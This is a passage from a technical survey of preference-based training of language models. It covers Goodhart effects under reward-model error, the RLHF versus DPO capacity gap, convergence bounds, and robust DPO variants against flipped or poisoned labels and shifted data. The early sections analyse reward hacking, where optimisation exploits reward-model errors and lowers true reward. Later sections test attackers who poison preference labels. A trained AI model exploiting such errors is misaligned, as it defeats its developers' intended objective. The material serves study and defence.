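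The Gibbs policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r^*/\beta}e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$. If $r^*$ and $\Delta$ are independent under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the second factor does not change the distribution of $r^*$. The trained policy then has the same expected true reward as $\pi^*$, but a larger KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the true reward has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. This result requires tails lighter than any exponential, because with an exponential tail the normalising constant $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.

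Independence is a strong assumption. A reward model that overrates confident answers, for instance, makes its largest errors on answers that are confidently wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and model optimisation as keeping only responses with $\hat r$ above a threshold $m$. When $r^*$ and $\Delta$ are jointly normal with mean zero, the expected true reward of those responses is approximately

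$$m\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, \hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}.$$

The bounds assume that the true reward $r^*$ has a larger variance than the error. This guarantees a positive covariance between $r^*$ and the estimated reward $\hat r$, so optimisation always increases the expected true reward. Without that condition, optimisation can reduce the expected true reward even when every tail is light. Suppose $r^*$ has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5. The covariance of $r^*$ and $\hat r$ is then −0.5. For normal variables, the Gibbs policy shifts the expected true reward by this covariance divided by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the expected true reward falls by 1 while the expected estimated reward rises by 4.

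An error that averages zero at every level of quality can also stop progress. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $r^*$ is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when $r^*$ lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Very high estimated rewards then come almost entirely from the middling responses, and the expected true reward never gets beyond 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

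In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which large errors occur only on responses with almost no true reward. The average true reward is 1 before selection. If the probability of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, selecting responses with $\hat r$ above 100 lowers the average to about 0.0001. If it falls as $1/x^3$, the average drops to about 0.000001, so the lighter tail does more damage. This reversal comes from how they linked error to true reward, so it is not a reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors in general.

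### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores on the generated texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. The evidence on Starling's scores for random tokens was mixed. One plot had an outlier that suggested a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which infers the shape of the tail from the largest values, was consistent with a light one.

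Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence found had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in expected reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the highest-reward 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

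Given these measurements, catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for those two models on those inputs. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only evidence that the errors are light-tailed. The errors also probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true reward eventually fell under heavy optimisation.

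Strictly speaking, no language reward model can be heavy-tailed, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, so the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward *effectively* heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum.

Setting a maximum reward makes the theorems apply again, but their bounds may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a developer clips the power-law reward at 1,000, and the one in a billion responses that reach this limit are all worthless. At $\beta = 0.1$, the Gibbs policy gives one of them more than 99.9% of the time, because the reward is 1,000 and the penalty is only 2.1. The uniform error is about 500, so the linear bound allows a regret of about 1,000. To prevent this collapse through the penalty alone, the developer would need a $\beta$ well above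 50, and the policy would then respond little to most ordinary differences in quality.

Clipping at a much lower value keeps the bounds informative, but it can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is itself heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the reward, the agent receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping threshold, however large.

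Another option is to replace the KL penalty with a *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha > 1$, which approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and penalises large probability ratios more heavily as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy whose order-2 divergence is at most $D$ can raise the estimated reward by at most $\sqrt{e^D-1}$ standard deviations. For the power-law reward in the table, limiting the order-2 divergence to 1 nat caps the rise in estimated reward at 1.1, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence leaves it unbounded.

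Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a bound for every Rényi order above 1 when the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws. They show that best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, avoids the problem because it can make no response more than $n$ times as likely as before. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties restrained extreme scores better than KL did, but the researchers had to amplify the tails artificially or attack the reward model to produce such scores. Their theorem limits only the rise in estimated reward, so it does not guarantee that true reward improves.

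### Models that cannot represent the right answer

A reward model or policy may be too limited to represent the optimum, even with unlimited data. Hong and colleagues bounded the regret this causes in online learning. In ordinary preference training, how much it harms the policy depends on which model is limited and on whether developers use two-stage training or DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods, assuming infinite data and perfect optimisation.

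If the policy and reward model are both adequate, two-stage training and DPO both reach $\pi^*$. If only the policy is limited, two-stage training finds the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not. If only the reward model is limited, DPO reaches $\pi^*$, but two-stage training may not.

They prove the gaps using an example with three responses. A and B have a true reward of 1, C has a true reward of 0, and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ produces each with probability 1/3. Each response has a single feature, which is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C.

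Suppose first that the policy can only multiply each response's probability by $e^{\theta\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the feature and $\theta$ is the only weight. Raising A relative to C then lowers B relative to C by the same factor. DPO fits people's preferences for A over C and for B over C, which push $\theta$ equally hard in opposite directions. Its loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, so the policy keeps giving C a third of the time, however bad C is. Two-stage training learns the correct rewards and then finds the available policy that earns the most. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time (giving B that often is equally good).

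Now suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model is linear in the feature. The reward model must give C a reward halfway between those of A and B, and by the same symmetry its best fit gives all three the same reward. Two-stage training therefore leaves the policy at $\pi_{\rm ref}$, while DPO finds $\pi^*$. The table shows the value of the regularised objective at $\beta = 0.1$, where $\pi^*$ achieves 0.960.

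| Which model is limited | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model | 0.667 | 0.960 |

In both failures, the reward that determines the policy, whether explicit or, as in DPO, implicit, has a uniform error of 0.5. The regret of 0.293 is well within the linear bound of 1. The bounds in $\varepsilon$ therefore still hold, but the statistical results showing that $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more comparisons do not.

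When both models are limited, the two methods perform equally if the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards that the policy can represent implicitly. Otherwise, either method may perform better. When the two sets of rewards match, collecting new comparisons from the current policy during DPO can help. It does not help in the example with the limited policy, even with a sampling method designed for online DPO.

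It is unclear which limitation matters more in practice. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on the value of everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's task harder for a network of the same size. But developers often use a smaller network for the reward model. OpenAI, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

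Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another GPT-2 model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, two-stage training did better with the limited policy, and online DPO did better with the limited reward model. Freezing layers also changes how a network trains, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of limiting what a model can represent.

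### Reward dimension and policy dimension

With finite data, a more complicated target also takes more comparisons to learn. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare a linear reward with $d_R$ weights and a log-linear policy with $d_P$ weights. Leaving out constants, coverage factors and a term for the KL penalty, they bound the loss from $n$ comparisons by

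$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for two-stage training}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 170,000 comparisons, 1,000 reward weights, 4,000 policy weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the two expressions are 0.08 and 0.24. Choosing the best $\beta$ for DPO, about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, reduces the second to 0.15.

The difference in rates, which makes the formulas seem to favour DPO for very large $n$, comes from the analysis. With good coverage, the quadratic bound also gives two-stage training a regularised regret of order $d_R/(\beta n)$. Shi and colleagues also point out that the two methods need the same number of comparisons if the reward and policy use the same features in a linear model. The difference in dimension is better supported than the difference in rates.

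Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that even the best linear reward matches only to within $\varepsilon_{\rm app}$. This mismatch adds $2\varepsilon_{\rm app}$ to the bound for two-stage training. For DPO, it adds the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\rm app}$ and a term of order $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best log-linear fit from $\pi^*$. They conclude that lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can remove the extra error for DPO.

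That works only if the divergence stays bounded, as they assume. But $\pi^*$ becomes more concentrated as $\beta$ falls. In the example with the limited policy, DPO's uniform policy has a divergence from $\pi^*$ of 2.9 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 33 at $\beta = 0.01$, so $\beta$ times the divergence rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

Shi and colleagues find a further advantage for two-stage training when the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. In a task with two-token responses, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity has a mean squared error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the best policy combines the reward with the probabilities of later tokens and so depends on many more features. They cite evidence that 4% to 8% of features matter in a real reward model. With 4,000 features, of which 5% matter, DPO's error rate is about 2.4 times the reward learner's,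 ignoring constants.

The proof of this gap also relies on an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical for large $d$. The bound for a practical alternative shrinks only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the practical bound is no better than that lower limit. On real preference data, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward learning did outperform DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

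### Training that stops short of the optimum

Bounds that treat the trained model as the Gibbs policy omit the shortfall $s$ that remains when training stops. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound this shortfall for gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that most increases the objective.

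They assume a linear reward with weights $\theta^*$ and a policy proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle}$, and they divide the reward by $\beta$ so that the penalty has weight 1. The gradient of the average objective over the training prompts then has a convenient form:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = V(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta).$$

The matrix $V(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over the prompts. When the gradient is zero, $\theta$ can differ from $\theta^*$ only in directions along which responses to the training prompts never vary. Such differences don't change the policy on those prompts, so training cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

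New prompts might vary in those directions, so Li and colleagues assume that the part of any feature vector that the training prompts miss shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of prompts. They then use *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much replacing one training prompt changes the result. The replacement changes the average gradient by only about $1/n$, so a policy with a small gradient on one set of prompts also has a small gradient on the other. In this model, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal objective value, so the policies trained on the two sets perform similarly.

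After $T$ steps, the policy's shortfall on new prompts is at most of order

$$T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}.$$

If each step uses only one randomly chosen prompt, the first term becomes $T^{-1/8}$. This bound improves with more steps, unlike standard stability bounds for problems of this kind, which get worse, but it improves slowly. The first term takes $n^2$ full steps or $n^4$ single-prompt steps to match the second. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million full steps or $10^{16}$ single-prompt steps.

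The constants can be larger still, because they contain the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V$. Suppose two equally likely responses have features 1 and 0 and a true reward gap of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy almost always gives the better response, so $V$ is only 0.000045. Even with exact optimisation, it then takes more than 190 million prompts, before counting logarithmic factors, to bring the bound below the full range of rewards. A small $V$ also makes the gradient small, which is one reason training can be slow when a policy's responses all earn similar rewards.

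Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every response, so their analysis leaves out reward error. If their theorem were applied to a linear $\hat r$ instead, it would bound the shortfall $s$ under $\hat r$, which can go into the earlier regret bound of $2\varepsilon + s$. It would not bound $\varepsilon$.

The analysis also omits much of how developers train language models. It uses fixed features, whereas a transformer learns its own. Developers sample a few responses to each prompt, but the analysis averages each gradient over all possible responses. The guarantee covers the step at which the gradient over all the prompts was smallest, while developers usually keep the last version of the model or the one that scores best on a test.

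## Can training be made robust to wrong or shifted preference data?

Training can be made partly robust to wrong or shifted preference data. If labels are wrong at random and developers know how often, they can correct the DPO loss so that the errors cancel on average. If developers expect prompts or preferences to change after training, they can minimise the worst loss over a set of similar datasets. These two methods can push the policy in opposite directions, and neither protects against every reward error.

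### Correcting for flipped labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $f$, whatever the prompt and responses. Write $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the DPO loss on a pair, where $u$ is the policy's margin for the recorded winner. A wrong label replaces $\ell(u)$ with $\ell(-u)$. Chowdhury and colleagues look for a combination $a\,\ell(u) + b\,\ell(-u)$ that equals the clean loss on average. This requires

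$$(1-f)\,a + f\,b = 1, \qquad (1-f)\,b + f\,a = 0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$, and using the fact that $\ell(-u) = \ell(u) + u$, gives

$$\hat\ell(u) = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(u) - f\,\ell(-u)}{1-2f} = \ell(u) - \frac{f}{1-2f}\,u.$$

If $f = 0.2$ and the policy puts the true winner ahead by a margin of 1, the clean loss is 0.313. The corrected loss is −0.020 when the label is right and 1.647 when it is wrong, so its average over 80% right and 20% wrong labels is also 0.313.

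An older remedy, conservative DPO, minimises $(1-f)\,\ell(u) + f\,\ell(-u)$, which equals $\ell(u) + fu$. The extra term $fu$ has the opposite sign to the extra term in the corrected loss. Flipped labels already make preferences look weaker than they are, and conservative DPO weakens them further. The table assumes a true reward gap of 2, many labels per pair, and two responses that are equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

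| Method | Target margin, 20% flips | Target margin, 40% flips | Probability of the better response, 40% flips, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.99 | 0.31 | 96% |
| Conservative DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 65% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 2 | 2 | above 99.99% |

The correction depends on an accurate value of $f$. If 10% of labels are wrong but the developer assumes 20%, the corrected loss for this pair has no minimum, and the margin grows until training stops. The same happens to any pair with a single label. Estimating $f$ is also hard, because a recorded preference of 73% could come from a gap of 1 with no flips or a gap of 2 with 20% flips. A developer can distinguish the two only by using pairs with near-unanimous preferences. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that $f$ is known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

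For log-linear policies, their bound on the raw-reward loss is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2f)}\sqrt{\frac{K d}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the same coverage factor as in their bound for plain DPO, $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and $d$ is the number of policy weights. The bound assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, flips at the same rate for every pair, and comparisons that test every direction. Flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2f)^2$, which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

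The main experiment used GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, noise-corrected DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised PPO's mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favoured the correction because the flips were random, as the theory assumes. The higher-scoring response also won every comparison before the flips, so increasing the margin between responses could do little harm.

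The true flip rate in Anthropic's dialogues is unknown, so the researchers assumed 10%. With Llama-2-7B, noise-corrected DPO raised the win rate by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

### Ignoring the pairs that look wrong

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

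$$-\tau \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\tau}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1 by default. Differentiating shows that each pair's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$ this is the probability that the policy itself assigns to the recorded label. Like Margin-Adaptive DPO, the method gives less influence to labels that contradict a model, but here the model is the policy in training.

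Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimisation, but its objective is the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ over reweightings $Q$ of the observed data $P$. It therefore optimises for a favourable dataset rather than the worst case. In their toy example with one clean pair (loss 0.1) and one flipped pair (loss 1.0), the clean pair gets 71% of the weight at $\tau = 1$.

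The Dr. DPO theorem states that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution within a set KL distance of the data. The observed data are at distance zero from themselves, so the bound should cover them, but in the toy example their average loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss is only 0.45. The bound does hold for the distribution that Dr. DPO selects.

The empirical results, from Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, are better than the theorem. Accuracy is measured for the implicit reward on test pairs. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the dataset's preferred response.

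| Measure | Flipped labels | DPO | Noise-corrected DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Win rate | 0% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the gain without added flips to errors already in the dataset. It is harder to explain why Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when they flipped 40% of the labels. Accuracy fell steadily for every method and is probably the more reliable measure.

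Dr. DPO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy has not yet learned, because both have a high loss. If a tenth of users want short answers and the rest want long ones, it will tend to give little weight to that tenth's labels. Methods designed for changing preferences do the opposite.

### How a Lipschitz constant bounds the damage from a shift

A distributionally robust version of DPO minimises

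$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell],$$

where $P$ is the observed distribution of comparisons, $D$ is some distance and $\rho$ is the radius. If the comparisons that users would make after deployment follow some $Q$ within the radius, the policy's average loss on them cannot exceed this maximum.

For one choice of $D$, Lipschitz continuity bounds the maximum directly. The *Wasserstein distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz in the data, so that moving a comparison from $z$ to $z'$ changes the loss by at most $L\,d(z,z')$. Under the cheapest way of moving $P$ to $Q$,

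$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z') - \ell(z)\big] \le L\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(z,z')\big] \le L\rho.$$

The worst expected loss therefore exceeds the observed one by at most $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant. The same bound follows from a duality formula used by Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z') - \lambda\, d(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

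Setting $\lambda = L$ means that no move gains more loss than it costs, so the supremum is just $\ell(z)$.

For a log-linear policy with fixed labels, the margin is $\beta\langle\theta-\theta_{\rm ref}, z\rangle$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The slope of $-\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so $L \le \beta\|\theta-\theta_{\rm ref}\|$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the weights are a distance of 20 from the reference, $L$ is at most 2, and a shift of 0.05 adds at most 0.1 to the loss. Minimising the bound keeps the weights near the reference, which is ordinary regularisation.

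The distance must also cover labels. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, a radius of $\rho$ allows a fraction $\rho$ of the labels to flip. A flip changes the loss by $|u|$, the absolute value of the margin, so $L$ is the largest $|u|$.

### Which shifts count as small?

The choice of $D$ matters because the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite if $Q$ contains anything that $P$ lacks. A KL set therefore contains only reweightings of the kinds of comparison already in $P$, whereas a total variation set also allows a share $\rho$ of the data to be replaced with anything.

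| Shift | Wasserstein | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reword every prompt slightly | Small | Infinite | 1, the maximum |
| A group's share rises from 10% to 20% | 0.1 times its distance from the rest | 0.044 | 0.1 |
| An unrelated new topic replaces 5% of the data | 0.05 times its distance from the old data | Infinite | 0.05 |

In the last two rows, the Wasserstein distance depends on how the developer measures distance between texts, for which there is no standard answer.

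### Letting the whole comparison vary

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply Wasserstein and KL sets to the entire data point (prompt, responses and label), which gives two methods, WDPO and KLDPO. Solving either exactly is impractical for a language model, so they use approximations.

WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

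$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z \ell_i\|^2}.$$

This is a local version of the Lipschitz bound that uses the root-mean-square slope at the observed data instead of the largest slope anywhere. The result that justifies this approximation requires $\rho$ to shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, the scale of sampling error, so the approximation has less support for a fixed change in users' preferences.

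KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. The exponent has the opposite sign to Dr. DPO's, so in the toy example the pair with the higher loss gets the 71% weight. If that pair's label is wrong, KLDPO fits the mistake faster than plain DPO does.

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the learned weights approach those that minimise the true worst-case loss at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, against 4 times for plain DPO. They suspect that the slower rate comes from their proof technique and leave open whether the rate can be improved. The constants are also large. With 4,000 features, $\beta = 0.1$ and weight vectors of length at most 5, the WDPO bound stays above the largest possible error until $n$ reaches about 12 billion. The theorem also requires every distribution in the set to cover every direction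 in weight space, which rules out a large radius.

In a test with GPT-2, the training preferences favoured text expressing fear over text expressing anger, and the evaluation preferences gradually reversed this. Plain DPO did best when the evaluation matched training and got worse as the two diverged, while both robust methods performed about the same throughout.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama models on a reward model's preferences and ran general benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from the DPO baseline's 62% to as much as 75%, and the mathematics score from 3% to as much as 24%, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 44% to 36% or less. The baseline looks weak, however, because Jian and Yang reported 75% for instructions and 20% for mathematics when they trained the same model with plain DPO, using the same reward model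 but a different recipe. Much of KLDPO's gain may therefore come from avoiding damage that a better DPO run would also avoid.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measure distribution shift by total variation and focus on changes in prompts. They develop robust versions of reward modelling, the policy optimisation that follows it, and DPO, which replaces both. For reward modelling and DPO, their uncertainty sets cover distributions over whole comparisons, not just prompts. In each batch, the algorithm moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest.

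Their guarantees concern optimisation. With a linear reward, the robust loss comes within order $s$ of its minimum after about $1/s^2$ steps, each on a batch of about $1/s^2$ comparisons. The result for DPO has the same form. Robust policy optimisation needs only about $\log(1/s)$ steps, but it requires batches of order $1/s^4$ and stronger assumptions about coverage.

They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs from other sources.

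| Radius $\rho$ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The gain in the average is within the standard errors. The collapse at larger radii is to be expected, because at $\rho = 0.4$ the hardest pair in each batch has over 40% of the weight and is often mislabelled.

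Robust DPO tolerated large radii better. Accuracy on one dataset from outside the training source, MT-Bench, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at $\rho = 0.4$. But accuracy on held-out data from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so emphasising hard pairs seems to help for reasons other than robustness to shift.

A change in prompts alone does not always require a robust method. If the policy can represent $\pi^*$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds for every prompt, then $\pi^*$ minimises the expected loss on each prompt, and so also under the worst mixture of prompts. Plain DPO then finds $\pi^*$ with enough data. Robustness to prompt shift is useful when data are scarce or the model cannot fit every prompt.

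### Letting only the label vary

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers control the prompts and responses but can never fully trust the preferences. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps each pair fixed and varies only the probability that the first response wins. It needs an estimate $q$ of that probability, for example from several annotators' votes or an AI judge's repeated verdicts. The worst case ranges over all $p$ with

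$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The loss is linear in $p$, so the worst $p$ is the end of this interval that disagrees most with the policy's preference. Substituting it gives the DPO loss plus $|u|\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, as long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1. This penalty is exact and adds almost no computation. It shrinks confident margins and sets weak ones to zero.

| Estimated preference | Margin under plain DPO | Margin under DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ |
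|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |

If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and the method is plain DPO, unless the developer softens the labels first.

Kim and colleagues prove that their training gradient is an unbiased estimate of the robust loss's gradient, but they give no bound on the policy's reward. If every true preference lies in its interval, the robust loss is at least as large as the loss under the true preferences. This condition often fails in their experiments. For example, if 90% of people prefer a response and 30% of the labels are flipped, the estimate falls to 66%. The interval then includes the true value only if $\rho$ is at least 0.26, but the largest value they tried was 0.1. At that setting, the robust loss trains the policy toward a margin of 0.04, which is further from the true margin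 of 2.20 than plain DPO's 0.66.

This may explain their results on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, where they trained Phi-3-mini and used another reward model as the truth.

| Win rate | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

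The paper's text says DPO-PRO had the best reward-based results at every noise level, but with 30% of labels flipped it did worse than both alternatives. Its advantage appears at 60%, where most labels are wrong and, short of reversing them, it is best to learn nothing from them. The 90% preference is then estimated at 42%, and DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ leaves the policy unchanged.

### Labels, prompts and groups together

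Jian and Yang's method, TPO, gives a separate radius to each of three kinds of shift. Divide the data into groups, such as populations of users. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g \omega_g\, \max_{Q_g}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\ell(u) + \rho_S\,\max(u,0)\big].$$

The group weights $\omega$ can differ from their training values by a limited total variation distance. Within each group, $Q_g$ can shift the prompts by a limited Wasserstein distance. The algorithm approximates this shift by perturbing each prompt's embedding in the direction that raises the loss. The last term is the exact worst case when each pair's label can flip with probability up to $\rho_S$.

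The flip term stops margins from growing without limit. For a pair with one label, the target margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, which is 4.6 at a radius of 0.01 and 2.9 at 0.05. For positive margins, the loss is the same as in conservative DPO with $\rho_S$ as the flip rate. Preparing for future flips adds a multiple of the margin to the loss, while correcting for past flips subtracts a multiple of the margin.

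The guarantee resembles that for WDPO. For log-linear policies and fixed penalties on the perturbations, the error in the weights shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so adding data to the large groups does not improve the bound.

The main experiment used six groups of emotional texts and shifted the data in three ways: changing the mix of groups, replacing words in the prompts with synonyms, and altering the preferences. Under all three shifts, TPO raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's average accuracy from 82.6% with DPO to 85.3%, and its accuracy on the worst group from 76.4% to 79.9%. The version of TPO that was robust only to prompt changes reached 84.4% on average and 79.7% on the worst group, so most of the gain came from robustness to prompt changes.

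Jian and Yang also tested deliberate poisoning. Noise-corrected DPO did best when an attacker flipped labels at random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. On general benchmarks, TPO mostly gained less than one percentage point over a sound DPO baseline. The exception was instruction-following, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 75.4% to as much as 79.6%.

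### The price when nothing shifts

A robust method fits the observed data less closely, which makes the policy worse if those data were right. In the earlier prompt with a true reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, if the developer knows the preference exactly, a policy trained using DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ gives the better response 67.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for $\pi^*$. Its raw-reward loss is 0.205 and its regularised regret is 0.073. Both are higher than for a policy trained on a reward model that halves the gap.

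The experiments show costs of varying size in tests without added noise or shift.

| Test | DPO | Robust methods |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional texts, Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy | 86.9% | Dr. DPO 84.8%, WDPO 84.9%, TPO 87.0% |
| Emotional texts, Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy | 88.8% | Dr. DPO 84.2%, WDPO 87.5% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 29.8% | DPO-PRO 32.6% or 27.2%, depending on $\rho$ |
| Public-health task, win rate | 55.0% | Dr. DPO 40.0%, DPO-PRO 35.3% |

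On Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO and WDPO had lower average accuracy than plain DPO under every kind of shift that Jian and Yang tried.

In the public-health task, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 to write reward functions for a programme in which health workers phone mothers. With 30% of labels flipped, the ranking reversed, and DPO-PRO's win rate was 63.9% against DPO's 45.0%. But DPO-PRO also did far better with flipped labels than with clean ones. Flipping labels should not help, so random variation between runs may be large. DPO-PRO's lead here is therefore uncertain evidence of robustness, and its 20-point deficit in the table is equally uncertain.

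TPO's lack of a measurable cost is encouraging, but it has more settings to tune than the methods it beat.

### When people do not follow the preference model

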